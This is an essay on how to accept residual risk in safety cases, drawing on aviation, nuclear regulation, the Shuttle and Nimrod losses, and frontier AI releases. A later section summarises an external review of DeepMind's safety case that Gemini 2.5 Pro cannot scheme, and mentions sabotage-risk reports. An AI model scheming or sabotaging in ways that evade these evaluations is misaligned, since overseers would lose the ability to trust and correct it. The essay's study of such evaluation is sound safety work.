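Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from aviation. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a new aircraft type has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and they certify it on that basis. If they certify ten types this way, they should expect about one to have such a fault. If the types are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. None of the ten safety cases would show this combined risk, because each covers only one type.

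### The chance of surviving a whole service life

The formula that turns confidence into a probability of failure covers a single demand, such as one flight. Bloomfield and Rushby extend it to a whole service life. A system gets through *n* independent demands either because it has no fault or because its fault never causes a failure:

P(survive *n* demands) = *C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Here *C* is the confidence that the system has no fault, and *f* is the probability that a faulty system fails on one demand. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not depend on *n*, so the chance of survival never falls below *C*. The table shows this for a confidence of 0.9 and an invented failure rate of 1 in a million flights.

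| Flights | Chance of no critical failure | The same chance if the type is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 1 million | 93.7% | 37% |
| 10 million | 90.0% | less than 0.01% |

This floor matters because aircraft regulators do not expect a catastrophic failure in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The Airbus A320 series, for example, had made more than 150 million flights by 2019. No test programme could come close to that number, but a confidence of 0.9 gives at least a 90% chance that no critical failure will ever happen.

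The floor gives no assurance about the one type in ten that has a fault. The safety of passengers on that type depends on the quantity in the last column of the table, so regulators also need evidence that a faulty type will probably survive for some time.

### What failure-free experience adds

A record of flights without a critical failure provides some of this evidence. To use it, assessors would normally have to say how likely each possible value of *f* was before the flights began, which is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on a proof by Strigini and Povyakalo that, in the worst case, every faulty system has the same failure rate, set at the most damaging value. Assessors who assume this worst case, a method called conservative Bayesian inference, need only the confidence *C*, the number *r* of flights completed without failure, and the planned total *n*.

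Bloomfield and Rushby report that if *C* is above 0.9 and *r* is more than a tenth of *n*, the chance of survival is well above the floor. The size of the improvement follows from the survival formula. After *r* flights without failure, the chance of completing all *n* is:

[*C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ] ÷ [*C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *f*)ʳ]

The chance of survival is lowest when the failure rate is moderate. A very high rate would probably have shown itself already, and a very low one will probably not matter in the remaining flights. With *C* at 0.9 and *r* at a tenth of *n*, the chance of survival is at least about 92.9%, so the experience has made a fairly modest reduction in the greatest possible chance of failure, from 10% to 7.1%. If *r* is half of *n*, the chance of survival is at least 97.4%.

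Flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights, far less than a tenth of a service life. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole service life. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports another six months with a larger fleet, and the process repeats. Under the one-tenth rule, 1,000 test flights support a total of 10,000 flights, which then support 100,000, and five such steps lead to 100 million.

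The floor of 90% still holds for the five steps together. Multiplying their worst cases, 92.9% each, gives only 69%, but that is too pessimistic here because each worst case assumes a different failure rate. All the flights are by one aircraft type, whose rate stays the same, and a type that has no fault today will not acquire one just by flying more.

Extending operation in steps does not remove a fault, and if engineers learn nothing along the way, the chance of an eventual critical failure could still be almost 10%. It helps because fewer aircraft are flying while experience is limited, and a less serious failure may reveal the fault before a critical one occurs. The FAA can then order repairs or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in 2013. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the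 long run, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. They add that this approach requires a genuine safety culture, which they think was missing when Boeing developed the 737 MAX.

The method also assumes that the system stays the same. A software update can introduce a fault that earlier flights could not have revealed, so experience with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

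### How US nuclear regulation treats small increases

Assessors of an updated system often compare it with the previous version. Bloomfield and Rushby mention "no worse than the old one" as a possible top claim for a new system. If this is strictly true of every version, the latest is no worse than the first. But if the comparison cannot detect increases in risk below 10%, each version could be 9% riskier than the one before, and nine such increases would more than double the original risk.

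The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to deal with this when a company wants to change a reactor or its procedures. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, guidance from 2018, uses the core damage frequency, which is how often per year of operation analysts expect an accident to damage the reactor's core. The NRC's response depends on how much the change would add:

| Increase per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
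|---|---|
| less than 1 in a million | considers the change without requiring a figure for the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| more than 1 in 100,000 | does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby. The NRC treats all these limits as approximate. It also expects the company to maintain the plant's safety margins and successive layers of protection, and to monitor the effects of the change.

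The bands alone would allow a large increase. Suppose a reactor starts with a core damage frequency of 10 in a million, and each change adds 0.9 in a million. Every change is in the lowest band, but a hundred of them raise the frequency tenfold, to 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The NRC wants companies to concentrate on reducing the risk if there are signs that the total is considerably above that level, but people could miss those signs if nobody has calculated the total.

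The NRC therefore also expects the decision process to track the cumulative effect of changes. Ideally, the company's risk model includes all earlier changes. If it does not, the company has to report the calculated effect of each missing change, the equipment and procedures it affected, and any commitments that helped to justify it. The commitments matter because a later change might remove a safeguard that an earlier approval depended on. For example, the NRC might let a company test a valve less often because operators will inspect it every day. A later proposal to stop the inspections might then look harmless to someone who does not know why they began.

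Once the model includes a change, the next increase is measured from the higher level. The total is still correct, but it no longer shows how much of the risk came from changes. The bands also set no separate limit on the sum of past increases, so a very safe reactor can gradually become one that only just meets the limit. This may be acceptable if the limit is right and the estimates are accurate. If the estimates are too low, the changes have used up the margin that protected people from that error.

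Companies can also submit several related changes together and have the NRC judge the net effect, but the NRC says they should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. One good reason for this rule is that estimates for rare events are usually less certain, so a definite increase in risk could be offset by a reduction that may not be real.

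In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting companies use numerical risk results when they approve certain changes themselves. Under the NRC's test, a change must cause "no more than a minimal increase" in how often accidents happen. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), each change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million per reactor-year, and the cumulative core damage frequency would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

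The proposal is stricter than the 2018 bands in one respect, because even the smallest of these changes would require a figure for the total. But company staff would judge whether safety margins and layers of protection were still adequate, which NRC staff now check when they review this kind of request. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal but notes that it gives companies little guidance on these judgements, and recommends that the NRC focus on them in its early audits. The audits should also check the running total, since a company that underestimates the increase from each change will underestimate the sum.

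### The Space Shuttle's waivers

NASA's Space Shuttle programme had a long list of accepted risks but no running total. The Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the programme's Critical Items List contained 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them in the most serious class.

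According to a review published by the National Academies Press after the 1986 *Challenger* accident, engineers classified each item on the list by the worst effect its failure could have, and the top class was for loss of life or of the vehicle. NASA's policy was not to fly with such items, so keeping one required a waiver with a written reason. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a count by the newspaper *Florida Today*, which found that *Columbia* had launched with 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when *Challenger* was lost.

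These counts leave out likelihood, so the total risk can't be calculated from them. If each of the 4,222 hazards had a 1 in a million chance of destroying the Shuttle on any flight, the total risk would be about 1 in 240 per flight, or roughly a one in three chance of at least one loss in a hundred flights. If each chance were 1 in 100 million, the total would be about 1 in 24,000 per flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no person or office in the Shuttle programme's management was responsible for assessing the combined hazards. By 2001 the programme had stopped requiring its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards to the Shuttle as a whole. Boeing analysed each subsystem separately, so it could miss dangerous interactions between them.

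The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also quotes a 1988 review that called waiver decisions subjective and found few formal criteria for them. The written reasons for waivers seemed biased towards proving that the design was safe. The Board criticised the programme for relying on past success in place of engineering tests, as it had with foam. Managers had seen foam hit the Shuttle without causing a disaster, and had come to tolerate it.

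The survival formula helps explain why that record was such weak evidence. The formula's floor comes from confidence that there is no fault, but NASA already knew about the foam. Without that floor, the chance of survival depends entirely on how often the known fault causes a disaster. A hundred flights without a loss from foam would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of such a loss was below about 3% per flight.

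NASA later removed many of the waivers. Shuttle manager Wayne Hale said clearing out-of-date paperwork would help managers concentrate on the real problems. This is a sensible reason to shorten the list, but deleting an obsolete waiver does not make the Shuttle safer.

### Marginal risk in AI releases

The developer of a new AI model can assess its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools. For example, if a model gives instructions for a cyberattack that anyone can find in a textbook, the marginal risk of those instructions may be close to zero, however dangerous the attack is.

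In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrower systems. They warn that new safety practices for the most capable models sometimes conflict with established risk management, or may even undermine it. In the established process, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses any risks. A developer that measures only marginal risk leaves part of that decision to its competitors, because each model they release changes the developer's baseline.

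Marginal risk is worth considering because a developer controls only its own release, and refusing to release a model protects nobody if equally dangerous ones are freely available. Also, if existing models had already pushed the total risk above the threshold, a test based only on the total would reject every new model, including a safer one that would draw users away from the dangerous ones. In nuclear regulation, the NRC's bands also apply to the increase in risk from each change.

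The main objection to measuring each increase against the existing risk is that the existing risk grows with each release. Suppose all available models together carry a 20 in a million chance per year of a catastrophe, the threshold for total risk is 100 in a million, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. If every release adds exactly 10%, the seventeenth takes the total above the threshold. If three developers take turns, each will have made only five or six releases by then, all within the 10% limit.

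Assessments of marginal risk can also miss an increase when two developers release models at about the same time. Suppose either model alone would raise the risk from 20 to 60 in a million, and releasing both would also raise it to 60, because the same people would misuse either one. Each developer can correctly say that its release adds no risk given the other's, even though the two releases together triple the risk.

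A policy that lets a developer weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model without them has a similar problem. One company's lapse becomes a reason for a second company to weaken its safeguards, and that decision can then justify a third company doing the same. The policy would be safer if the developer had to show publicly that the rival's model was as dangerous and that weakening its own safeguards would not increase the total risk. Showing that the total would not increase is hard, because a second unprotected model may reach more people or help with a part of an attack that the first could not.

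The comparison may also become outdated. If a rival adds safeguards to its model or withdraws it, the model that once added almost no risk may become the main source of it. The developer cannot withdraw that model if it has published the weights, the files needed to run it. A model can also become more dangerous after its release because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, what it can do depends on prompting and on the tools people connect to it.

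Marginal risk therefore helps work out what one decision will change, but it is a poor test of whether the resulting risk is acceptable. The NRC can combine the two questions because one company is responsible for a reactor's total risk. The total risk from all AI models is in much the same position as the Shuttle's, because no developer is responsible for it.

### A fixed baseline and a running total

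Developers can prevent much of this drift by measuring every change from the same baseline: the last version that passed a full assessment, with its date and estimated risk. The baseline stays the same when a new version goes into use. Developers keep a running total of every later increase and decrease in risk, including those too small to need approval.

Suppose a full assessment put the machine's risk at 60 in a million per year, below the threshold of 100 in a million, and engineers have since proposed six software updates.

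| Version | Change, in millionths per year | Running total | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 60 | – |
| Update 1 | +8 | 68 | +13% |
| Update 2 | +9 | 77 | +13% |
| Update 3 | −5 | 72 | −6% |
| Update 4 | +10 | 82 | +14% |
| Update 5 | +9 | 91 | +11% |
| Update 6 | +10 | 101 | +11% |

A reviewer who allowed each update to add at most 15% would approve all six, even though the sixth would take the machine above the threshold. If the developers had agreed to repeat the full assessment whenever the running total passed 80, they would have done so at the fourth update, while they still had room to make repairs.

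They should decide in advance which events will reopen the assessment:

- The running total reaches a stated share of the threshold, such as 80%.
- The system is about to exceed ten times the use it has already had without a critical failure. This limit comes from the conservative Bayesian result, so it applies only if confidence that the system has no fault is at least 0.9.
- A failure or near miss reveals a fault that the safety case did not include.
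- Something that justified an earlier approval is no longer true, for instance because someone has removed a safeguard or a rival has withdrawn its model.
- A fixed period, such as two years, has passed since the last full assessment.

The limit on use would be very demanding for AI. Ten thousand trouble-free trials would support only 100,000 uses, and a popular model could pass that number within hours of its release. Developers may also be unable to justify a confidence of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby note that once a system that uses machine learning has been built, it may be infeasible to find reasons why it has the properties claimed for it. A developer could still release a model to a small group first and expand access in stages, but it could not use this formula to decide how fast to expand.

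AI developers also need a dated list of the models and tools that were available at the baseline. In the example of releases that each add 10%, the tenth looks like a 10% increase when compared with the models available just before it, but the total is then 159% above the fixed baseline. A single developer can make this comparison without knowing its rivals' plans, but keeping the combined risk below a threshold would require a regulator or an agreement among developers.

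Eventually so much has changed since the baseline that nobody can estimate the differences reliably, and the developers need another full assessment to set a new baseline. They should keep the old figure beside the new one and compare the new total with the original threshold. Otherwise, each time they reassess, they could accept all the increases since the last assessment and start counting again from zero.

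## What a final assessment may accept

When the developers have classified every doubt and added up the risks, someone has to decide whether the system may go into use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the only residual doubts at this final assessment should be "those whose risks are categorized negligible and those categorized minor but manageable". Developers have to eliminate or reduce any other risk by changing the argument or the system.

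### Two stricter wordings

In their two-page summary of October 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter rule, with "all but negligible risks eliminated". Srivatsan Varadarajan and colleagues, who worked on the Clarissa software, are also stricter. On a page of their 2024 paper that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, they call an argument sound only when "human evaluators attest that the residual risks are negligible".

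Suppose the developers of the machine have reduced the hundred warnings to ten, with a total risk of 50 in a million per year, and an owner keeps the number at ten. The published rule allows these warnings to remain because they are a manageable group of minor risks. Under the stricter rule, the developers would have to resolve all ten, because a warning that may hide a dangerous fault is not trivial. The developers of the two-fault system would also have to resolve their doubt about a third fault, which is unlikely but not trivial.

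The stricter rule saves work later. Minor risks need an owner, a cap and regular counts for as long as the system is in use, and an organisation may neglect these after a few years. But the rule also gives developers a reason to call a minor risk negligible, since they could not otherwise finish, and then nobody counts it. Developers have less reason to mislabel a risk if the final assessment can accept it as minor.

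The wordings also differ in when residual risks must be checked. Under the published rule, people can find an argument logically sound before anyone has assessed its residual risks. In Varadarajan and colleagues' version, the argument is not sound until someone attests that those risks are small. Since people calculate confidence only for sound arguments, they could not report high confidence in a case whose residual risks nobody had examined. The earlier check is an improvement, and it would work just as well if evaluators could also accept minor but manageable risks.

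Bloomfield and Rushby probably did not mean to change the rule. They describe the summary as a memory aid that does not replace the longer documents, and its "negligible" may be shorthand for any risk small enough to leave. However, if "the residual risks are negligible" covers all the risks together, it supplies the overall test that the published rule lacks. It is best to use the published rule for each group and add a test of the total.

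### The assessor's checks

An assessor can make the checks in this order, starting with failures that are easy to find:

1. The developers have refuted, repaired or classified every defeater, and none of the doubts that remain is significant.
2. Every minor risk belongs to a group with an owner, a cap on the number of doubts and a cap on their total risk. The group is within both caps.
3. All the groups together, including the negligible ones and any combinations of faults that cross groups, are below the threshold.
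4. Every group that the developers call negligible has a written justification, with the estimated risk of one doubt and the largest number they expect.
5. The search for doubts was thorough enough that those still undiscovered are unlikely to push the total over the threshold.
6. A named person with authority over the decision accepts the remaining risk.
7. The record lists the events that will reopen the assessment.

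Suppose the machine reaches final assessment with these residual doubts and a threshold of 100 in a million per year:

| Residual doubts | Class | Total risk, in millionths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 warnings from the analyser, at 5 each | minor, in a capped group | 50 |
| 23 doubts about sensors, tests and maintenance, at 1 each | minor, in capped groups | 23 |
| Style warnings, at the assumed maximum of 5,000 | negligible | 5 |
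| All residual doubts | | 78 |

The total is below the threshold, with 22 in a million to spare for doubts that nobody has found. To judge whether that is enough, the assessor can have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team found 20 of the 23 doubts about sensors, tests and maintenance, the other found 15, and 12 were on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's doubts, so it may have found about 60% of all the doubts there are. That would mean there are about 25 doubts, of which about two are missing. At 1 in a million each, those two would raise the total to 80 in a million.

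If only 5 doubts had been on both lists, the same calculation would give about 60 doubts, of which the teams had found 30. The known risks would then total 85 in a million, and the missing ones would bring the total to 115 in a million, above the threshold. Comparing lists can therefore expose a poor search. A low estimate of missing doubts doesn't prove that the search was good, because the estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same doubts, and the missing doubts may be worse than the known ones.

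### Recording the verdict

Assessors record their decision in the sentencing statement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it open with one of three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient to make a judgement. An assessor can use the last verdict to refuse a system without proving that it is dangerous.

The assessor then gives reasons for trusting the verdict, using the suggested headings. They state that they understand the system and how critical the decision is, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim, and find the evidence sufficient. They also describe which doubts they explored, what evidence could disprove the case, and how they dealt with possible biases.

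None of these headings requires the total residual risk or the name of the person who accepts it. For the machine, an assessor could add that the residual risk is 78 in a million per year against a threshold of 100 in a million, that the safety manager may allow no more than ten analyser warnings, and that the production director accepts the risk. The heading on evidence that could disprove the case is a good place to list what will reopen the assessment, such as an eleventh warning or a total risk above 90 in a million per year.

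An assessor can easily sign a sentence such as "I understand the system" without understanding much. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker has to support this claim with evidence. The evidence should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen under changed conditions, challenge it and revise it. They also state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

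The production director, for instance, might have to predict how the total risk would change if the engineers were twice as likely to dismiss a real fault. The correct answer is that the risk from the ten warnings would rise from 50 to 100 in a million, raising the total from 78 to 128 in a million. The researchers have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer.

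### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. In a recent safety case that took four years to complete, the manufacturer had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

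*The Nimrod Review* is the official inquiry's report. According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard around the hot pipe, was in both categories. Because the categories overlap, the share of hazards with at least one label was between 40% and 70%.

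At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the work properly. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

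The assessor's first check would have stopped this case under either version of the acceptance rule, because an open hazard is an open defeater, and an unclassified one has no class that would allow it to remain. The people who signed could have found the problem by counting the open hazards in the hazard list, without estimating any risk or realising that H73 was the hazard that mattered.

Haddon-Cave warns about safety cases that make this step easy to skip. A diagram may include the claim that the developers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the status of those hazards is less clear-cut. Someone who reads only the diagram will think the argument is complete.

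Closing every entry would not have been enough, though. The inquiry also found errors in how BAE Systems had categorised risks, so a more diligent team might have changed an accurate "Open" to a mistaken "acceptable". The search for doubts was also poor, as none of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to prepare the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They would have been an obvious source of doubts, because Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks dating from the 1970s.

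Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. But the Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, which DE&S counts among the most significant results of his inquiry.

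### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro left defeaters open, without figures or reasons for accepting them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers conclude that nobody can accept the residual risks of a safety case while it has unmitigated defeaters.

How serious this is depends on what the case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They applied the standards for a deployment decision, under which the case fails the first check. But in a research paper, a list of open defeaters is useful because other researchers can see where the argument needs work.

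The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They never saw a hazard analysis or a full description of the system, and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have had some of this material and not published it, so some gaps in the published case may not be gaps in its analysis. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

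The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's own bias. Robin Bloomfield also helped to design the review, so the team was judging DeepMind's work by a method he had helped to create. Some of the criticisms, such as the objection to an argument that uses "or", matter mainly to people who follow that method. But a developer should give reasons for accepting a risk whatever method it uses.

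The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of the most capable humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. An estimate of the residual risk has to concern actual use, so much of the doubt remains even when test results are good.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that many safety cases for frontier AI treat a system as safe because developers tested it at the end and found no problem. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe largely because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. If AI developers start looking for doubts just before release, the doubts that would have been easiest to remove earlier may already be built into the model, and accepting them may be much cheaper than training the model again.

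Companies that build on someone else's model inherit its doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Its safety case draws on DeepMind's, but the researchers withdrew the argument about human oversight that it would have inherited. They also raised three doubts about whether RobotCorp could stop using the agent in time:

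- RobotCorp may take too long to respond after it detects a problem.
- The agent's capabilities may grow during the period that the safety case covers.
- The agent's code may already be in robots that customers have bought.

Taking the agent out of use would not remove that code, so the last doubt needs its own risk estimate and an owner who can recall or update the robots.

### Grades such as "very low"

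Anthropic's risk reports describe residual risk with phrases such as "low" and "very low but not negligible". If "negligible" means what it does in Assurance 2.0, a "very low but not negligible" risk would fail the stricter acceptance rule. It could pass the published rule, but only as a minor risk in a group kept below a threshold.

On their own, these phrases do not specify a probability, a type of harm or a period. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry considers a risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Without such figures, one reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in a million per year and another 1 in 1,000. The total annual risk from ten models with this grade could then be anything from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

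Ziosi and colleagues find that most of the thresholds AI developers publish concern capability. If a model reaches a certain level of skill, for example at helping with cyberattacks, the developer adds safeguards or stops the release. Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the same skill is more dangerous if more attackers can use it or if their targets have weak defences. A developer can therefore show that a model is below every capability threshold without showing that its risk is "low".

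The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin for safeguard failures, weaknesses in the tests and later improvements in the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. The code also lets developers express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so they can follow it without producing figures that can be added together.

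Outside reviewers can check the evidence behind a grade. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from the summer of 2025 and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. But a developer and a reviewer may both sign a statement that a risk is "very low" when the developer means 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer means 1 in 1,000. They could avoid this by each writing down a probability range before comparing grades.

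A usable definition could be short. For instance, a developer could define "very low" as a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year that a model's own actions cause more than a hundred deaths. If the evidence is too weak to support such a narrow range, the developer should give a wider one. If the wider range includes the threshold, the grade cannot justify accepting the risk.

### Accepting the overall risk

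Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system after risk-reduction measures be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. A provider therefore cannot approve a long list of hazards just because each risk is acceptable on its own, or excuse one unacceptable risk because the rest of the system is very safe. But the article gives no numerical threshold for either test and no method for combining risks across hazards. It covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

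Ziosi and colleagues conclude that overall risk acceptance "remains underdeveloped" in frontier AI. Developers' safety frameworks tend to deal with each risk separately, and often leave the criteria for the combined risk implicit or omit them. Established risk management has several methods for combining risks. Analysts may use a weighted sum, or account for how one risk affects another. Under the "globally at least equivalent" principle, they may accept an increase in one risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much.

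These methods are hard to apply when one model could contribute to financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, and discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If the risks are measured in the same unit against the same threshold, it must, because the total cannot be smaller than any one of them.

When harms are measured in different units, a developer could set a separate limit for each kind and require the model to meet all of them. Nobody would then have to decide how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as one death. But a model at 90% of the limit for five kinds of harm would pass, while one at 110% of a single limit and close to zero on the others would fail, even though many people might prefer it. Calculating which model is better requires first deciding how much each harm matters.

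### Who may accept a risk for other people

In US civil aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to show that their aircraft meet it. Frontier AI developers usually set their own criteria and judge whether they have met them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have written that society, not the company, should decide whether a harm is severe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case replied that, while society has no consensus, the company still has to state what scale of harm the case covers.

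Both positions are reasonable. A developer has to choose a figure to complete its assessment, but choosing one does not give it the right to impose that risk on others. If it publishes the figure before the assessment, other people can at least object, and the developer cannot quietly change the figure to fit the result.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, consider this problem for robots that go on learning after they leave the factory. They argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, and that even a closely aligned robot may leave a risk that society finds unacceptable. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise the assessment later. They compare this to a playground, where builders cannot prevent every fall but can limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground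 beneath it.

The comparison works well for limiting harm, but less well for consent. Parents can look at a climbing frame and keep their children off it, but a hospital's patients or a bank's customers have no similar choice about the model used in a cyberattack on that institution. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who may legitimately choose a robot's values when not everyone can take part. It is similarly unclear who may accept the risk.

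Some researchers want the public to help set the criteria, for example through panels that represent different groups. Ziosi and colleagues cite these proposals but leave the question open. A panel could reasonably decide how much risk of death a society should tolerate in return for a model's benefits, but it would be less suited to deciding whether an engineer had misread a warning. This suggests that a public body should set the threshold and technical assessors should judge whether the system meets it.

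People outside a company have even less say when it uses a model only internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that little is known about how they decide to do so. If such a model could help cause a disaster beyond the company, the people at risk may not know that anyone has accepted that risk on their behalf.

Even when a regulator sets the threshold, the people exposed to a risk can improve the assessment. After the loss of the Nimrod, the air force's commander-in-chief, Sir Clive Loader, wanted air and ground crews to take part in any review of its safety case. He argued that they knew most about how the aircraft operated and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. The machine's operators are in the same position, so the production director should show them the threshold, the total and the list of remaining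 doubts before accepting the risk.
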